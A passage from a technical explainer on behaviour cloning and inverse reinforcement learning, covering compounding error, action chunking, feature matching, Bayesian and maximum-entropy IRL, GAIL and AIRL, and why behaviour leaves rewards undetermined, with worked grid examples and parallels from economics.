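The proof uses pairs of systems that the learner cannot tell apart. In both, the demonstrator never lets the state stray in one direction, so the record contains no examples of how to correct such a deviation. Suppose the clone responds to a deviation x in that direction with the action ax. For one choice of parameters, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.5 + a in the first system and by a − 0.875 in the second. The deviation shrinks only when this factor is between −1 and 1. Because the two factors are always 2.375 apart, no value of a makes the deviation shrink in both systems. Even the best compromise, a = −0.3125, makes its size grow by about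 19% per step in both.

Doing nothing would be safe in both systems. The first is stable when left alone because movement in a second direction damps the deviation. But the demonstrator's actions cancel this damping, and so do those of a faithful clone.

The bound covers every method that learns only from recordings, provided that the resulting policy is smooth, depends only on the current state, and has the same random variation (if any) in every state. It therefore applies to IRL without further practice, and even to offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recordings that include the rewards. Working out what the demonstrator wants does not protect the learner here, but knowing the dynamics would, because the learner could then consider only policies that keep the true system stable.

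Policies outside this class can avoid this problem. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler system, in which each step multiplies the deviation x by either ρ or −ρ, with ρ above 1, and then adds the action. The learner does not know which sign is correct. If it alternates between actions of −ρx and ρx, one of them will cancel the deviation completely. Choosing between the two at random, or switching between them abruptly as x changes, can also work. These methods suit this particular system, and it is unclear how far they extend to real robots.

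If the system is unstable without the demonstrator, no kind of policy is guaranteed to avoid exponential growth in error. The lower bound on the error then grows as 2^H, up to a cap, when the state has enough dimensions. But ordinary cloning avoids exponential growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path and the demonstrator keeps the system stable.

These are worst-case results, and many continuous systems are easier. Foster and colleagues' walking task also has continuous actions, and longer horizons did no harm. In simulations of the hard system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that the clone's behaviour got worse during training while its validation loss fell, and that random actions beat every learned policy. Diffusion Policy, which can represent more complicated choices, did better than a plain clone and improved further when it carried out four or eight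 actions at a time.

### Acting in chunks and disturbing the demonstrator

Action chunking means carrying out several actions before looking at the state again. It is common in robotics and gives its name to ACT, one of the policies Cowling tested with the green ball. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain why it can prevent compounding error. A clone that reacts at every step also reacts to its own deviations, and may amplify them. During a chunk it does not react, so a system that is stable when left alone has time to damp the deviations.

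They prove that, in such a system, the squared error along the whole trajectory is at most a constant times the squared error on the demonstrator's states, and that this constant does not depend on the horizon. The chunks have to be long enough, but the required length grows only logarithmically with the quantities that describe the system's stability. The proof also assumes that each chunk is what some stable policy would do in an imagined, possibly inaccurate version of the dynamics.

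Their experiments support this explanation. They trained policies on 100 demonstrations of a difficult simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool. Carrying out slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while merely predicting further ahead made much less difference. The policies could see the full state and the demonstrator was deterministic, so chunking was not just making up for missing information or varied demonstrations.

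Chunking often suits robot arms because the policy only chooses where the hand should go, and a fast low-level controller steers it there and corrects disturbances. Chunking failed badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task that has no such controller.

For systems that are unstable without control, Zhang and colleagues change the data instead. They add a small random disturbance to each of the demonstrator's actions before it takes effect, but record the intended action. The data then include the demonstrator's recoveries from being pushed off course. The clone's mistakes will also enter through its actions, so the disturbances tend to push the system in the directions where those mistakes would grow fastest. If the dynamics and the policies are smooth and the demonstrator keeps the system stable, the bound on the squared trajectory error grows only linearly with the horizon.

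Recording the intended action rather than the disturbed one matters. In one HalfCheetah test, the disturbances were about 0.4 on each component of the action, on a scale from −1 to 1. Clones trained on the disturbed actions failed badly, while those trained on the intended actions improved. Keeping some undisturbed trajectories also helps, because disturbances can push the demonstrator off its normal path and leave too few examples of it. The exact proportion of undisturbed trajectories mattered little once there were enough disturbed ones.

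With large enough disturbances, this method did about as well as DAgger on HalfCheetah, even though it collected all its data before training. On a simulated humanoid it was more reliable, because DAgger's early policies performed badly and led to less useful states. The demonstrator no longer has to answer questions, but someone must be able to disturb its actions while it works, so the method cannot be used with an existing driving log.

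## How is a reward function inferred from behaviour?

Cloning only estimates action probabilities, while IRL looks for a reward function that would have produced them under some decision rule. Every step on the grid has a reward of −1, so the unknowns are r_A and r_B, the rewards for ending a trip at A or at B. If every trip ends at one or the other, a trip to A has a total reward of r_A − 2 and a trip to B has a total reward of r_B − 4.

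### Rewards that would make the behaviour optimal

The first algorithms, in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the demonstrator acts optimally. Suppose the observer has seen a single trip to A. If that trip was optimal, no trip to B can be worth more, so

r_A − 2 ≥ r_B − 4.

The trip shows only that B is worth at most 2 more than A. A could be worth far more than B, or it could be worth less and the agent chose it because it is closer.

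The record also contains one trip to B. If that trip was optimal too, the inequality must hold in both directions, so r_B is exactly r_A + 2. The agent must then value B more than A but be indifferent between the two trips, so assuming optimality doesn't explain why it went to A nine times and to B only once.

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) gives the general form of the inequality. Call the demonstrator's action in each state a₁. The demonstrator's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

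(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 in every state.

R lists the reward of each state, P_a holds the transition probabilities for action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state under the demonstrator's policy. The inequality therefore means that the demonstrator's action leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those reached by any other action. It is linear in R, so a linear program can search for rewards that satisfy it.

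Many reward functions make the observed behaviour optimal, including one that is zero everywhere, so the observer needs a way to choose among them. Ng and Russell prefer reward functions that put the demonstrator's action ahead of the next best by a wide margin. They cap the size of the reward in each state and subtract a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, which pushes the reward to zero in most states.

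In a simplified version for whole trips, the same observed trip can lead to different inferred rewards, depending on the penalty weight λ. After one trip to A, the margin is r_A − r_B + 2. Raising r_A by 1 or lowering r_B by 1 adds 1 to the margin and λ to the penalty. So if λ is below 1, r_A rises to the cap and r_B falls to the opposite extreme, while if λ is above 1, both are zero.

Ng and Russell also give a version for observers who have only a sample of trips. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe a state, such as a car's speed. The observer finds weights under which the demonstrator does better than a set of candidate policies, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the set and repeats. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe this version as not very practical, but an important first step.

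### Matching the demonstrator's results

Abbeel and Ng kept this loop in 2004 but gave up on finding the true reward. Let φ(s) be the list of features of state s. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals it accumulates on average:

μ(π) = E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)].

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, w · φ(s), the policy's expected return is w · μ(π). A learner with the same feature expectations as the demonstrator therefore earns the same return, whatever the weights are. If their feature expectations are within a distance ε, their returns differ by at most ε, provided the absolute values of the weights sum to no more than 1.

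A trip on the grid has three relevant features: the number of steps, whether it ends at A and whether it ends at B. Their averages in the record are 2.2, 0.9 and 0.1. A learner that goes to A on nine trips in ten and otherwise takes any shortest route to B has the same averages. It therefore gets the same average reward as the agent, even though the observer doesn't know r_A and r_B.

The algorithm has four steps:

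1. Start with any policy and work out its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

The learner can then mix the policies by picking one at random at the start of each trip. On the grid, it would need only two policies, "always go to A" with probability 0.9 and "always go to B" with probability 0.1.

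Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds, and that with k features it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k / δ)

demonstrations for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ. With 15 features, about 19,000 demonstrations would ensure with 95% confidence that the shortfall is below a tenth of the largest possible return. The demonstrator need not be optimal, but the guarantee is only that the learner will do about as well.

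In practice, Abbeel and Ng needed far less data. One of them drove a simulated car in five styles for two minutes each, and the algorithm reproduced every style using 15 features for the lane and the distance to the nearest car. They chose the final policies by inspection. The inferred weight on collisions was −0.077 for a careful driver and 0.234 for one who tried to hit as many cars as possible. Abbeel and Ng guarantee performance but not the weights. For a third driver, who stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, the weight was slightly positive (0.009), although this driver was not trying to hit anyone.

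They also compared the algorithm with three kinds of direct copying on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. It came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the copying methods needed. However, it had the advantage of being given the dynamics and 64 features that matched the regions over which the hidden reward was constant. Two of the copying methods had to use the same action probabilities throughout each region, so they could never match the expert.

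### A probability for each reward

Matching features gives the observer a good policy but no measure of how plausible different rewards are. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), supply one by applying Bayes' rule to rewards. They assume that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, so a single mistake no longer rules a reward out:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × Π P(a | s, R), with the product over every recorded pair of state s and action a.

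The calculation is easier to follow on the grid if the agent makes one choice per trip, between the two destinations. With β = 1, the rule gives

P(A) = exp(r_A − 2) / (exp(r_A − 2) + exp(r_B − 4)).

Suppose the observer starts with three equally probable hypotheses about the difference between the rewards:

| r_A − r_B | Predicted share of trips to A | Probability after the ten trips |
|---|---|---|
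| −2 | 50% | 2% |
| 0 | 88% | 70% |
| 2 | 98% | 28% |

If the observer allows any difference, the best fit is the one that predicts odds of exactly 9 to 1. This requires r_A − r_B + 2 = ln 9, so

r_A − r_B = ln 9 − 2 ≈ 0.20.

Most of the agent's apparent preference for A therefore comes from A being nearer. An agent that valued the two places equally would still go to A on 88% of its trips.

With only ten trips, the estimate has a standard error of about 1. If the tenth trip had also gone to A, the best fit would have been an infinite preference for A. A prior that makes extreme rewards improbable prevents this. The observer can also use the prior to express knowledge about the task. For example, Ramachandran and Amir suggest one prior for worlds where most states have negligible rewards, and another for planning problems where a few states are goals and the rest are worth little.

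They also show that when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's penalty is equivalent to a Laplacian prior, which is a belief that most rewards are close to zero. The algorithm then returns the most probable reward under that prior.

An observer who wants a policy can average over the reward hypotheses instead of choosing one. The value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so the policy with the smallest expected loss is the one that is optimal for the average reward. In the table, the average difference is about 0.53, so the best policy always goes to A. The clone still goes to B on one trip in ten. The Bayesian learner treats trips to B as probable errors, which helps only if they were errors.

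When there are many states, the observer cannot list every reward function, so Ramachandran and Amir take a random walk through the possible ones, tending to stay where the posterior is high, and average the reward functions visited. Each move changes the reward slightly, and the program recomputes the optimal policy only when the old one stops being optimal. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, this method gave more accurate rewards and better policies than Ng and Russell's algorithm. The demonstrators were deliberately imperfect, which suits a method that allows for errors. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces the computation further by exploring possible values instead of rewards, since calculating rewards from values is much easier than the reverse.

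### Choosing among whole routes

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) criticises both previous methods. Many mixtures of policies can match the same features, and Abbeel and Ng give no reason to prefer one. The Bayesian method specifies action probabilities, but applying the Boltzmann rule at each step can favour some routes over others that are just as good.

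For example, suppose the agent always takes a shortest route to B and chooses with equal probability between equally good steps. The six possible routes have the same length and reward, but they aren't equally likely. The two along the edges of the grid each have a probability of 1/4, because the agent has no choice left once it reaches a corner. The four through the middle cell each have a probability of 1/8, because they involve another choice.

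Of the distributions over routes that match the demonstrator's average features, Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy. For deterministic dynamics, this gives the Boltzmann rule for whole routes, with β set to 1. A route ζ with total features f_ζ has the probability

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ),

where θ holds the reward weights and Z(θ) is the sum of the numerator over all the routes considered. Routes with equal rewards are now equally probable, so each of the six has a probability of 1/6.

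To find the weights, the observer maximises the log-probability of the recorded routes. Its gradient is

demonstrated features − expected features,

with both averaged per trip. The observer raises the weight of any feature that occurs more often in the record than the model predicts, and lowers it in the opposite case. With deterministic dynamics there are no false peaks, so following the gradient leads to the best fit.

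On the grid, let the agent choose among the seven shortest routes, and start with r_A = r_B = 0. The model predicts that 55% of trips will end at A, but the record has 90%. The gradient is therefore 0.35 for r_A and −0.35 for r_B, and the two rewards move apart until the model also predicts 90%. This happens when

r_A − r_B = ln 54 − 2 ≈ 1.99.

The estimate is ten times the earlier one because B now has six routes and A has one, so only a stronger preference for A explains why the agent didn't go to B more often. The right estimate depends on the agent's choice set. It is 0.20 if the agent picks a destination and then a route, and 1.99 if it weighs every route separately.

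Allowing detours can cause a worse problem, an infinite Z(θ). If the agent can wander around the grid indefinitely, each extra step multiplies the number of routes by about 2.8 and the weight of each by 0.37, so longer routes together outweigh shorter ones and the sum never converges. Ziebart and colleagues warn that this can happen even when every step has a negative reward. In their experiments they considered only reasonably good routes, mainly to save time.

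The observer can calculate the expected features in two passes without listing every route, which would be impossible on a real map. The first pass works backwards from the possible end points and adds up the weights of all the routes that continue from each state. These sums give the probability of each action. The second pass works forwards from the start and calculates how often the agent is expected to visit each state.

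Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose cars had recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which they described with 22 features such as road type, speed and kind of turn. They trained each model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403. The models knew where each trip started and ended and had to predict the route:

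| Model | Average distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% shared | Average log-probability of the real route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Boltzmann rule at each step | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Maximum entropy over routes | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

Maximum margin planning, an earlier method, looks for weights under which the demonstrated route scores better than the alternatives by a wide margin. The maximum-entropy model did best on every measure, but its lead in predicting routes was modest, and simply choosing the fastest route did fairly well. Its lead was larger in the probability it gave to the real routes, which was typically about three times what the stepwise rule gave them.

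The model was given the destinations and learned what drivers look for in a route. In the grid, by contrast, the cost of a step is known and the rewards of the destinations must be inferred. The model used the same weights for every destination. Ziebart and colleagues contrast this with an earlier model that learned the probability of each turn directly. That model needed separate probabilities for every destination, so it had very little data for each.

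Their original treatment of random dynamics was only an approximation. Ziebart later developed a more general version, maximum causal entropy, which works step by step but defines the value of a state differently:

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), with the sum over every action a available in s.

This "soft" value is higher when a state has more good continuations. Of the three shortest routes from (0,1) to B, two continue east and one continues north, so the agent goes east with probability 2/3. All six routes are then equally probable again.

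### What the observer has to assume

These methods can repair gaps in the record that cloning cannot, but they rely on more assumptions:

- The observer knows the demonstrator's decision rule. Ramachandran and Amir's method, for instance, allows for random errors but not for an agent that is still exploring. Feature matching can do without this assumption only because it does not try to identify the true reward.
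- The observer knows the dynamics, can practise in the same environment, or has enough recorded transitions to estimate what each action does.
- The observer knows the discount factor. Suppose B is worth 10. Without discounting, the nine trips in ten imply that A is worth 10.2, but with γ = 0.9 they imply that it is worth only 8.8, so the preferred place changes.
- The features can express the reward. Abbeel and Ng show that a small error here does limited damage, but a reward that depends on something missing from the features may be impossible to approximate.

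Even when all of these hold, behaviour rarely fixes a unique reward.

### Policies and rewards from a contest

IRL takes a lot of computation because every change to the reward means solving another planning or reinforcement learning problem. This may be unnecessary if the observer only wants a policy. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) showed that inferring a reward with maximum causal entropy and then optimising it produces a policy that visits every pair of state and action exactly as often as the demonstrator does. This holds when the reward can be any function of state and action, with no penalty on its size.

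They measure this with the policy's occupancy,

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s), with the sum over all time steps t.

On the grid, the recorded occupancy is the table of counts divided by ten, which gives 0.9 for going east from the start. An occupancy determines the policy, except in cells the policy never enters. A learner that matches the recorded occupancy perfectly therefore behaves exactly like the clone. In this account, the inferred reward rises for cell-action pairs the learner visits too seldom and falls for those it visits too often.

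The two approaches differ when the learner doesn't match the demonstrator's behaviour exactly. Cloning penalises wrong actions only in states the demonstrator visited. Occupancy matching also penalises the learner for being in states the demonstrator never visited, such as (1,1), so a learner that strays has an incentive to return. It learns how to return by practising, which a clone trained only on recordings cannot do.

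Exact matching is a poor aim with limited data, because it forbids everything that happens to be missing from the record. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, relaxes it with a contest between the policy and a classifier called the discriminator. The discriminator D(s, a) learns to tell the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the learner's, while the policy learns by reinforcement to make them harder to tell apart. As *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) writes it, the discriminator maximises

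E_demonstrator[log D(s, a)] + E_learner[log(1 − D(s, a))],

and the policy tries to make this maximum as small as possible, with a bonus for varied actions. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) describes the result as minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, between the two occupancies.

GAIL needs no model of the dynamics, and Ho and Ermon found that it beat competing methods by a wide margin on complex simulated control tasks. But it does not give the observer a usable reward. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) points out that once the learner matches the demonstrator, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere. For this reason, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully count GAIL as IRL. GAIL lies between direct policy learning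 and IRL because it uses a temporary reward to train the policy but does not produce a lasting estimate of what the demonstrator wants.

Fu and colleagues' own method, AIRL, builds a reward into the discriminator:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)).

If f can be any function of state and action, it ends up equal to the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy. This is a valid reward in the original environment, but it merely tells the learner to copy the demonstrator. AIRL therefore splits f into parts:

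f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function h accounts for how promising each state is, which leaves g to represent the reward. If the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, and the connections between states meet a technical condition, g equals the true reward up to a constant. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, AIRL did about as well as GAIL in the original environments and much better when the dynamics changed.

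### Cloning first, reward afterwards

Economists separately developed much the same model, called "dynamic discrete choice", which applies the random-utility idea to sequences of decisions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if the random amounts added to the options' utilities follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, this model predicts the same behaviour as maximum causal entropy. No record of states and actions can show whether the agent's choices vary because of hidden influences or because it acts partly at random.

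*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses ideas from both fields to separate the inference into standard tasks. It starts from the reward that AIRL tries to avoid, the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s).

Under this reward, the soft value of every state is log Σ π(a | s) = log 1 = 0. The future therefore does not affect the agent's choices, and the Boltzmann rule returns the original policy. If any reward that explains the behaviour is acceptable, cloning alone solves the maximum-entropy problem.

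To pick out a more meaningful reward, the observer needs outside knowledge, which the paper calls a normalisation. For instance, the observer may know that doing nothing always has a reward of zero. More generally, the observer fixes the average reward in each state at g(s), where the average gives each action a weight μ(a | s). The method, GenPQR, then works as follows:

1. Fit the demonstrator's policy by cloning or another method, and take the logarithm of its probabilities.
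2. Estimate by repeated regression the function Q that satisfies Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γ E[Σ μ(b | s′) Q(s′, b)], where the recorded next states s′ stand in for the dynamics.
3. Set r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ μ(b | s) Q(s, b) + g(s).

The sums are over every action b. If the agent on the grid only ever considered the two recorded routes, the calculation can be done by hand. The logarithms of the clone's probabilities add up to −0.11 on the trip to A and −2.30 on the trip to B. The total rewards of the trips must differ by the same amount, about 2.20. The known step penalties account for 2 of this, which leaves r_A − r_B ≈ 0.20 as before.

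The full method requires the demonstrator to take every action sometimes, since the logarithm of a zero probability is infinite. Its error bound also gets worse as the rarest action becomes rarer. Recovering a reward this way is therefore hardest when the demonstrator never varies its actions, even though such a demonstrator is the easiest to clone.

The paper compares GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that relies on records of one reference action with a known reward. Both used the same policy estimate, which came from AIRL, and each figure is an average over 100 simulations:

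| Trajectories | Share of reference actions | DeepPQR's squared error | GenPQR's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR had the greatest advantage when data were scarce, because it also learns from the other actions. But even in the largest of these tests, the correlation between the estimated and true rewards was only 0.73. The reference action in the tests had a reward of zero, as assumed, but someone observing real behaviour could not check this from the record.

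An observer who wants to compare policies can often skip the regressions, because the paper proves that using log π(a | s) as the reward gives the same difference in value between any two policies as the normalised reward does, as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. The exact reward matters when the dynamics or discount factor changes, or when the observer wants to interpret the reward.

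### Rewards for language models

Developers often train language models to reason by rewarding correct answers, but many tasks have no automatic way to check an answer. For these tasks, they can instead fine-tune the model on expert solutions, which is cloning. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) note that a model trained this way can be fragile when its own reasoning departs from the examples. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they adapt AIRL to infer a reward for the steps of an expert's reasoning, so that the model can learn from its own attempts.

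*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) uses a contest closer to GAIL's, with questions and expert answers as its data. One model reasons about each question and writes an answer, while a critic compares that answer with the expert's and tries to identify the expert's. Both use reinforcement learning to learn to reason, without a program that checks whether the answer is right. The critic rewards resemblance to an expert's answer, so an incorrect answer could in principle earn a high reward if it resembled one.

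*rePIRL* (2026) acknowledges that a developer who only wants to match the expert could learn the policy directly. It argues for recovering a reward because developers can combine it with other rewards. For example, if the expert's reasoning is accurate but full of redundant steps, they can add a length penalty and train the model to be more concise than the expert.

A reward represented by a neural network is hard to inspect. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to write candidate rewards as computer code, then improves them through an evolutionary search guided by expert trajectories. In tests on simulated robots, simple tasks with written instructions and Android phone use, the resulting rewards produced strong policies. A developer can read and correct the code before using it for training.

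## What does behaviour leave undetermined about the reward?

An IRL method returns one reward function, or a distribution over several, but part of that answer comes from the method rather than the data. Even if the observer had enough data to know the agent's policy exactly, and also knew the dynamics, the discount factor and the decision rule, infinitely many reward functions would explain the behaviour equally well.

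The simplest reward function that fits any behaviour is a constant. If every action in every state has the same reward c, an agent that acts forever earns c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ) whatever it does. Every policy is then optimal, including the one the observer saw. Another reward function that always fits gives 1 for the action the agent takes in each state and 0 for all others, which amounts to assuming that the agent wants to do what it does. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem back to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover a controller's costs from its optimal policy.

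A Boltzmann-rational agent reveals more about its reward, because how often it makes a worse choice depends on how much worse that choice is. If the reward were constant, the agent on the grid would go north from the start as often as east. It went east nine times in ten, so the observer can rule out a constant reward, but a large family of other rewards still fits the behaviour.

### Moving reward along a route

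In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to change a reward function without changing the best policy. It is called potential shaping. The observer picks any bounded function Φ of the state, called the potential, and replaces the reward r with

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over T steps, the extra terms add up to

Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), with the sum over t = 0 to T − 1.

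In the sum, the first term at each step cancels the second term at the next, leaving only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). If the agent acts forever and γ is below 1, γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero. If the trip finishes, it is enough to set Φ to zero in a final state that all trips share. Either way, shaping changes the return of every trajectory from s_0 by the same amount, −Φ(s_0), so the ranking of policies, including which is best, stays the same.

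On the grid, treat stopping as a separate action that earns r_A at A or r_B at B and ends the trip. Let Φ be 5 at A and 0 everywhere else. A step into A now earns 4 instead of −1, a step out of A earns −6, and stopping at A earns r_A − 5. The direct trip to A still totals r_A − 2:

−1 + 4 + (r_A − 5) = r_A − 2.

The route to B that passes through A still totals r_B − 4, so the observer cannot tell whether the agent enjoys arriving at A or stopping there. This problem did not arise in the earlier grid calculations only because they were done as if the reward of −1 per step was known.

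### What the probabilities determine

The same ambiguity appears in the Boltzmann formula. Dividing the probability of one action by that of another cancels the denominator, so

log(π(a | s) / π(b | s)) = β [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)].

With β = 1, the odds of 9 to 1 at the start mean that going east is worth about 2.20 more than going north. The two values could be 2.20 and 0, or 102.20 and 100. Potential shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in s, so the differences between actions stay the same.

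Cao and colleagues describe exactly which rewards fit. They assume that the agent takes every action sometimes and values each state by the "soft" value from maximum causal entropy. For any function v of the state, there is then exactly one reward that produces the policy π and makes v the soft value:

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

The observer can choose v freely. Setting v to zero gives the log-probability reward that GenPQR starts from, and any other choice gives a reward that differs from this one by a potential.

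Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. The grid has 24 possible steps and two places to stop, so there are 26 rewards to find. Each has a matching probability, but the probabilities in each of the nine cells must add up to 1, so only 17 can vary independently. The remaining nine unknowns are the values of v, one per cell. More trips would improve the estimates of the 17 probabilities but would not help determine v.

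### The same result in economics

Economists reached this result first, through dynamic discrete choice models. John Rust showed in 1994 that choices alone do not determine the rewards in these models. In 2002, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar gave the classic account of what choices leave undetermined. Kang credits them with proving that, when the dynamics and discount factor are given, choices determine the rewards essentially up to a potential.

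IRL has the same gap because, under the Gumbel assumption, dynamic discrete choice predicts the same behaviour as maximum causal entropy. The two fields differ more in how they use the reward. IRL researchers often want to train a machine to do a task, while economists want to predict how people would respond to a new policy and whether they would be better off. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied too little for past changes to show how a cut would affect buyers. Researchers instead inferred buyers' preferences under the high tax and used them to simulate other rates. A reward that merely fits past behaviour may not be good enough for a study like this.

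### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Ambiguity about the reward is harmless if every reward that fits the behaviour leads to the same predictions about the questions the observer cares about. Suppose the agent on the grid enjoys sunshine, which adds 10 to its reward on sunny days. Nothing it does affects the weather, so the bonus never changes its choices. The observer cannot detect the bonus but can predict every trip without it. The ambiguity would matter only if the agent could move somewhere sunnier.

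The extra 5 for entering A can lead the observer to predict the wrong behaviour when the environment changes. Suppose the observer records rewards by cell and action, so that going east from (1,0) earns 4. A gate then closes between (1,0) and A, and an agent that tries to go east stays where it is. Under the original reward, each attempt earns −1, and the agent should walk round through (1,1) and (2,1). Under the shaped reward, each attempt earns 4, so the observer would predict that the agent keeps trying to go east for as long as it can.

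Both rewards fit the old trips perfectly. The second fails because it rewards going east as if that still led to A. If the observer had assigned the 5 to arriving at A instead of trying to go east, a failed push would earn −1 and the prediction would be correct. Potential shaping is harmless under any dynamics if the potentials are evaluated at the states the agent actually reaches, but not if the observer has averaged them into a reward for each action under the old dynamics.

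Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, show which predictions can still be identified when the reward cannot. The table applies their results to the grid, with β = 1 and a choice between the two destinations. At present 90% of trips go to A, and r_A − r_B is about 0.20, but the levels of r_A and r_B are unknown.

| Change | Does past behaviour determine the new behaviour? | Example on the grid |
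|---|---|---|
| Add a known amount to some rewards | Yes | A bonus of 3 at B cuts trips to A to 31% |
| Remove an action | Yes | If nobody can stop at A, every trip ends at B |
| Multiply all rewards by the same number | Yes | Doubling them raises trips to A to 99% |
| Multiply only some rewards | Usually not | Doubling r_B cuts trips to A to 77% if r_B is 1, but to 6% if it is 5 |
| Change the dynamics | Usually not | The closed gate |

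The gate could belong in either of two rows. If the agent knows it can no longer choose to go east from (1,0), the gate has removed an action, and the agent would take the same detour under both rewards. Its behaviour would differ between the rewards only if going east is still possible and has a different result.

Predictions of how one group of people would behave with another group's rewards are also uncertain, except in special cases. Economists make such predictions to ask, for example, how much of a labour-market gap comes from differences in preferences.

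Welfare is harder to predict than behaviour. Doubling all the rewards on the grid has a definite effect on where the agent goes. But the agent gains only if its trips had positive value to begin with, and loses if they had negative value, and an observer cannot tell which from the record. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that an observer must be able to determine the new behaviour to determine the new welfare, but that this is not always enough.

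### Fixing some of the rewards in advance

Economists usually fill the gap by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state. Let a₀ be an action whose reward is always zero, and let β be 1. Kang's proof that this is sufficient has three steps:

1. The log-probability ratios give the difference in value between a₀ and every other action.
2. Since a₀ earns nothing now, its value is the discounted soft value of what follows. Its value is also V(s) + log π(a₀ | s), by the Boltzmann formula. Putting the two together gives V(s) = γ E[V(s′) | s, a₀] − log π(a₀ | s), which has only one solution when γ is below 1.
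3. With V known, the reward of every action follows from Cao and colleagues' formula, with V in place of v.

Kang calls this assumption a normalisation because it does not limit the preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". The two views are compatible. The observer can fit any behaviour after making the assumption, so a mistaken assumption cannot be detected from the data. If the true reward of a₀ is 1 in every state instead of 0, all the inferred rewards are too low by 1, which is harmless. If it varies from state to state, the error acts like an unwanted potential. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) notes that the same assumption is harmless in models of one-off choices, where only the differences between options matter and the choice does not affect later states.

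Kalouptsidi and colleagues show how badly the assumption can distort predictions in a simulated market that firms may enter and leave. Researchers have to fix the running costs, the entry cost or the closing value (what a firm recovers when it closes), and they commonly set one of them to zero. If they set running costs to zero, staying in the market looks very profitable, so the inferred entry costs and closing values have to be inflated to explain why firms ever stay out or leave. A subsidy that pays a fixed percentage of the entry cost then looks much more powerful than it is, and the model predicts that firms will enter and leave repeatedly to collect it. If they set closing values to zero instead, the inferred entry costs are too low or even negative, and the predicted effect of the subsidy may have the wrong sign.

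Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same problem in real data on American farmland. An earlier model of whether owners plant crops had set some of the costs of switching land use to zero. They used resale prices to measure how much the land was worth to its owners, and found that the prices were inconsistent with zero costs. The original and corrected models predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. But they predicted different responses, in some cases in opposite directions, to a rise in the cost of replanting, which is similar to a tax on fertiliser. Resale prices could test the zero-cost assumption because they measured value directly, which records of choices cannot do.

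The observer can also restrict the form of the reward, for instance by assuming that it depends only on the state, as in AIRL. On the grid, this can still leave the reward undetermined. Suppose the cells are coloured like a chessboard, with the start, A and B all black. Every step changes colour, so every trip from the start to A or B visits one more black cell than white. Adding 5 to the reward of each black cell and subtracting 5 from each white one therefore adds 5 to every trip and doesn't change the agent's choices.

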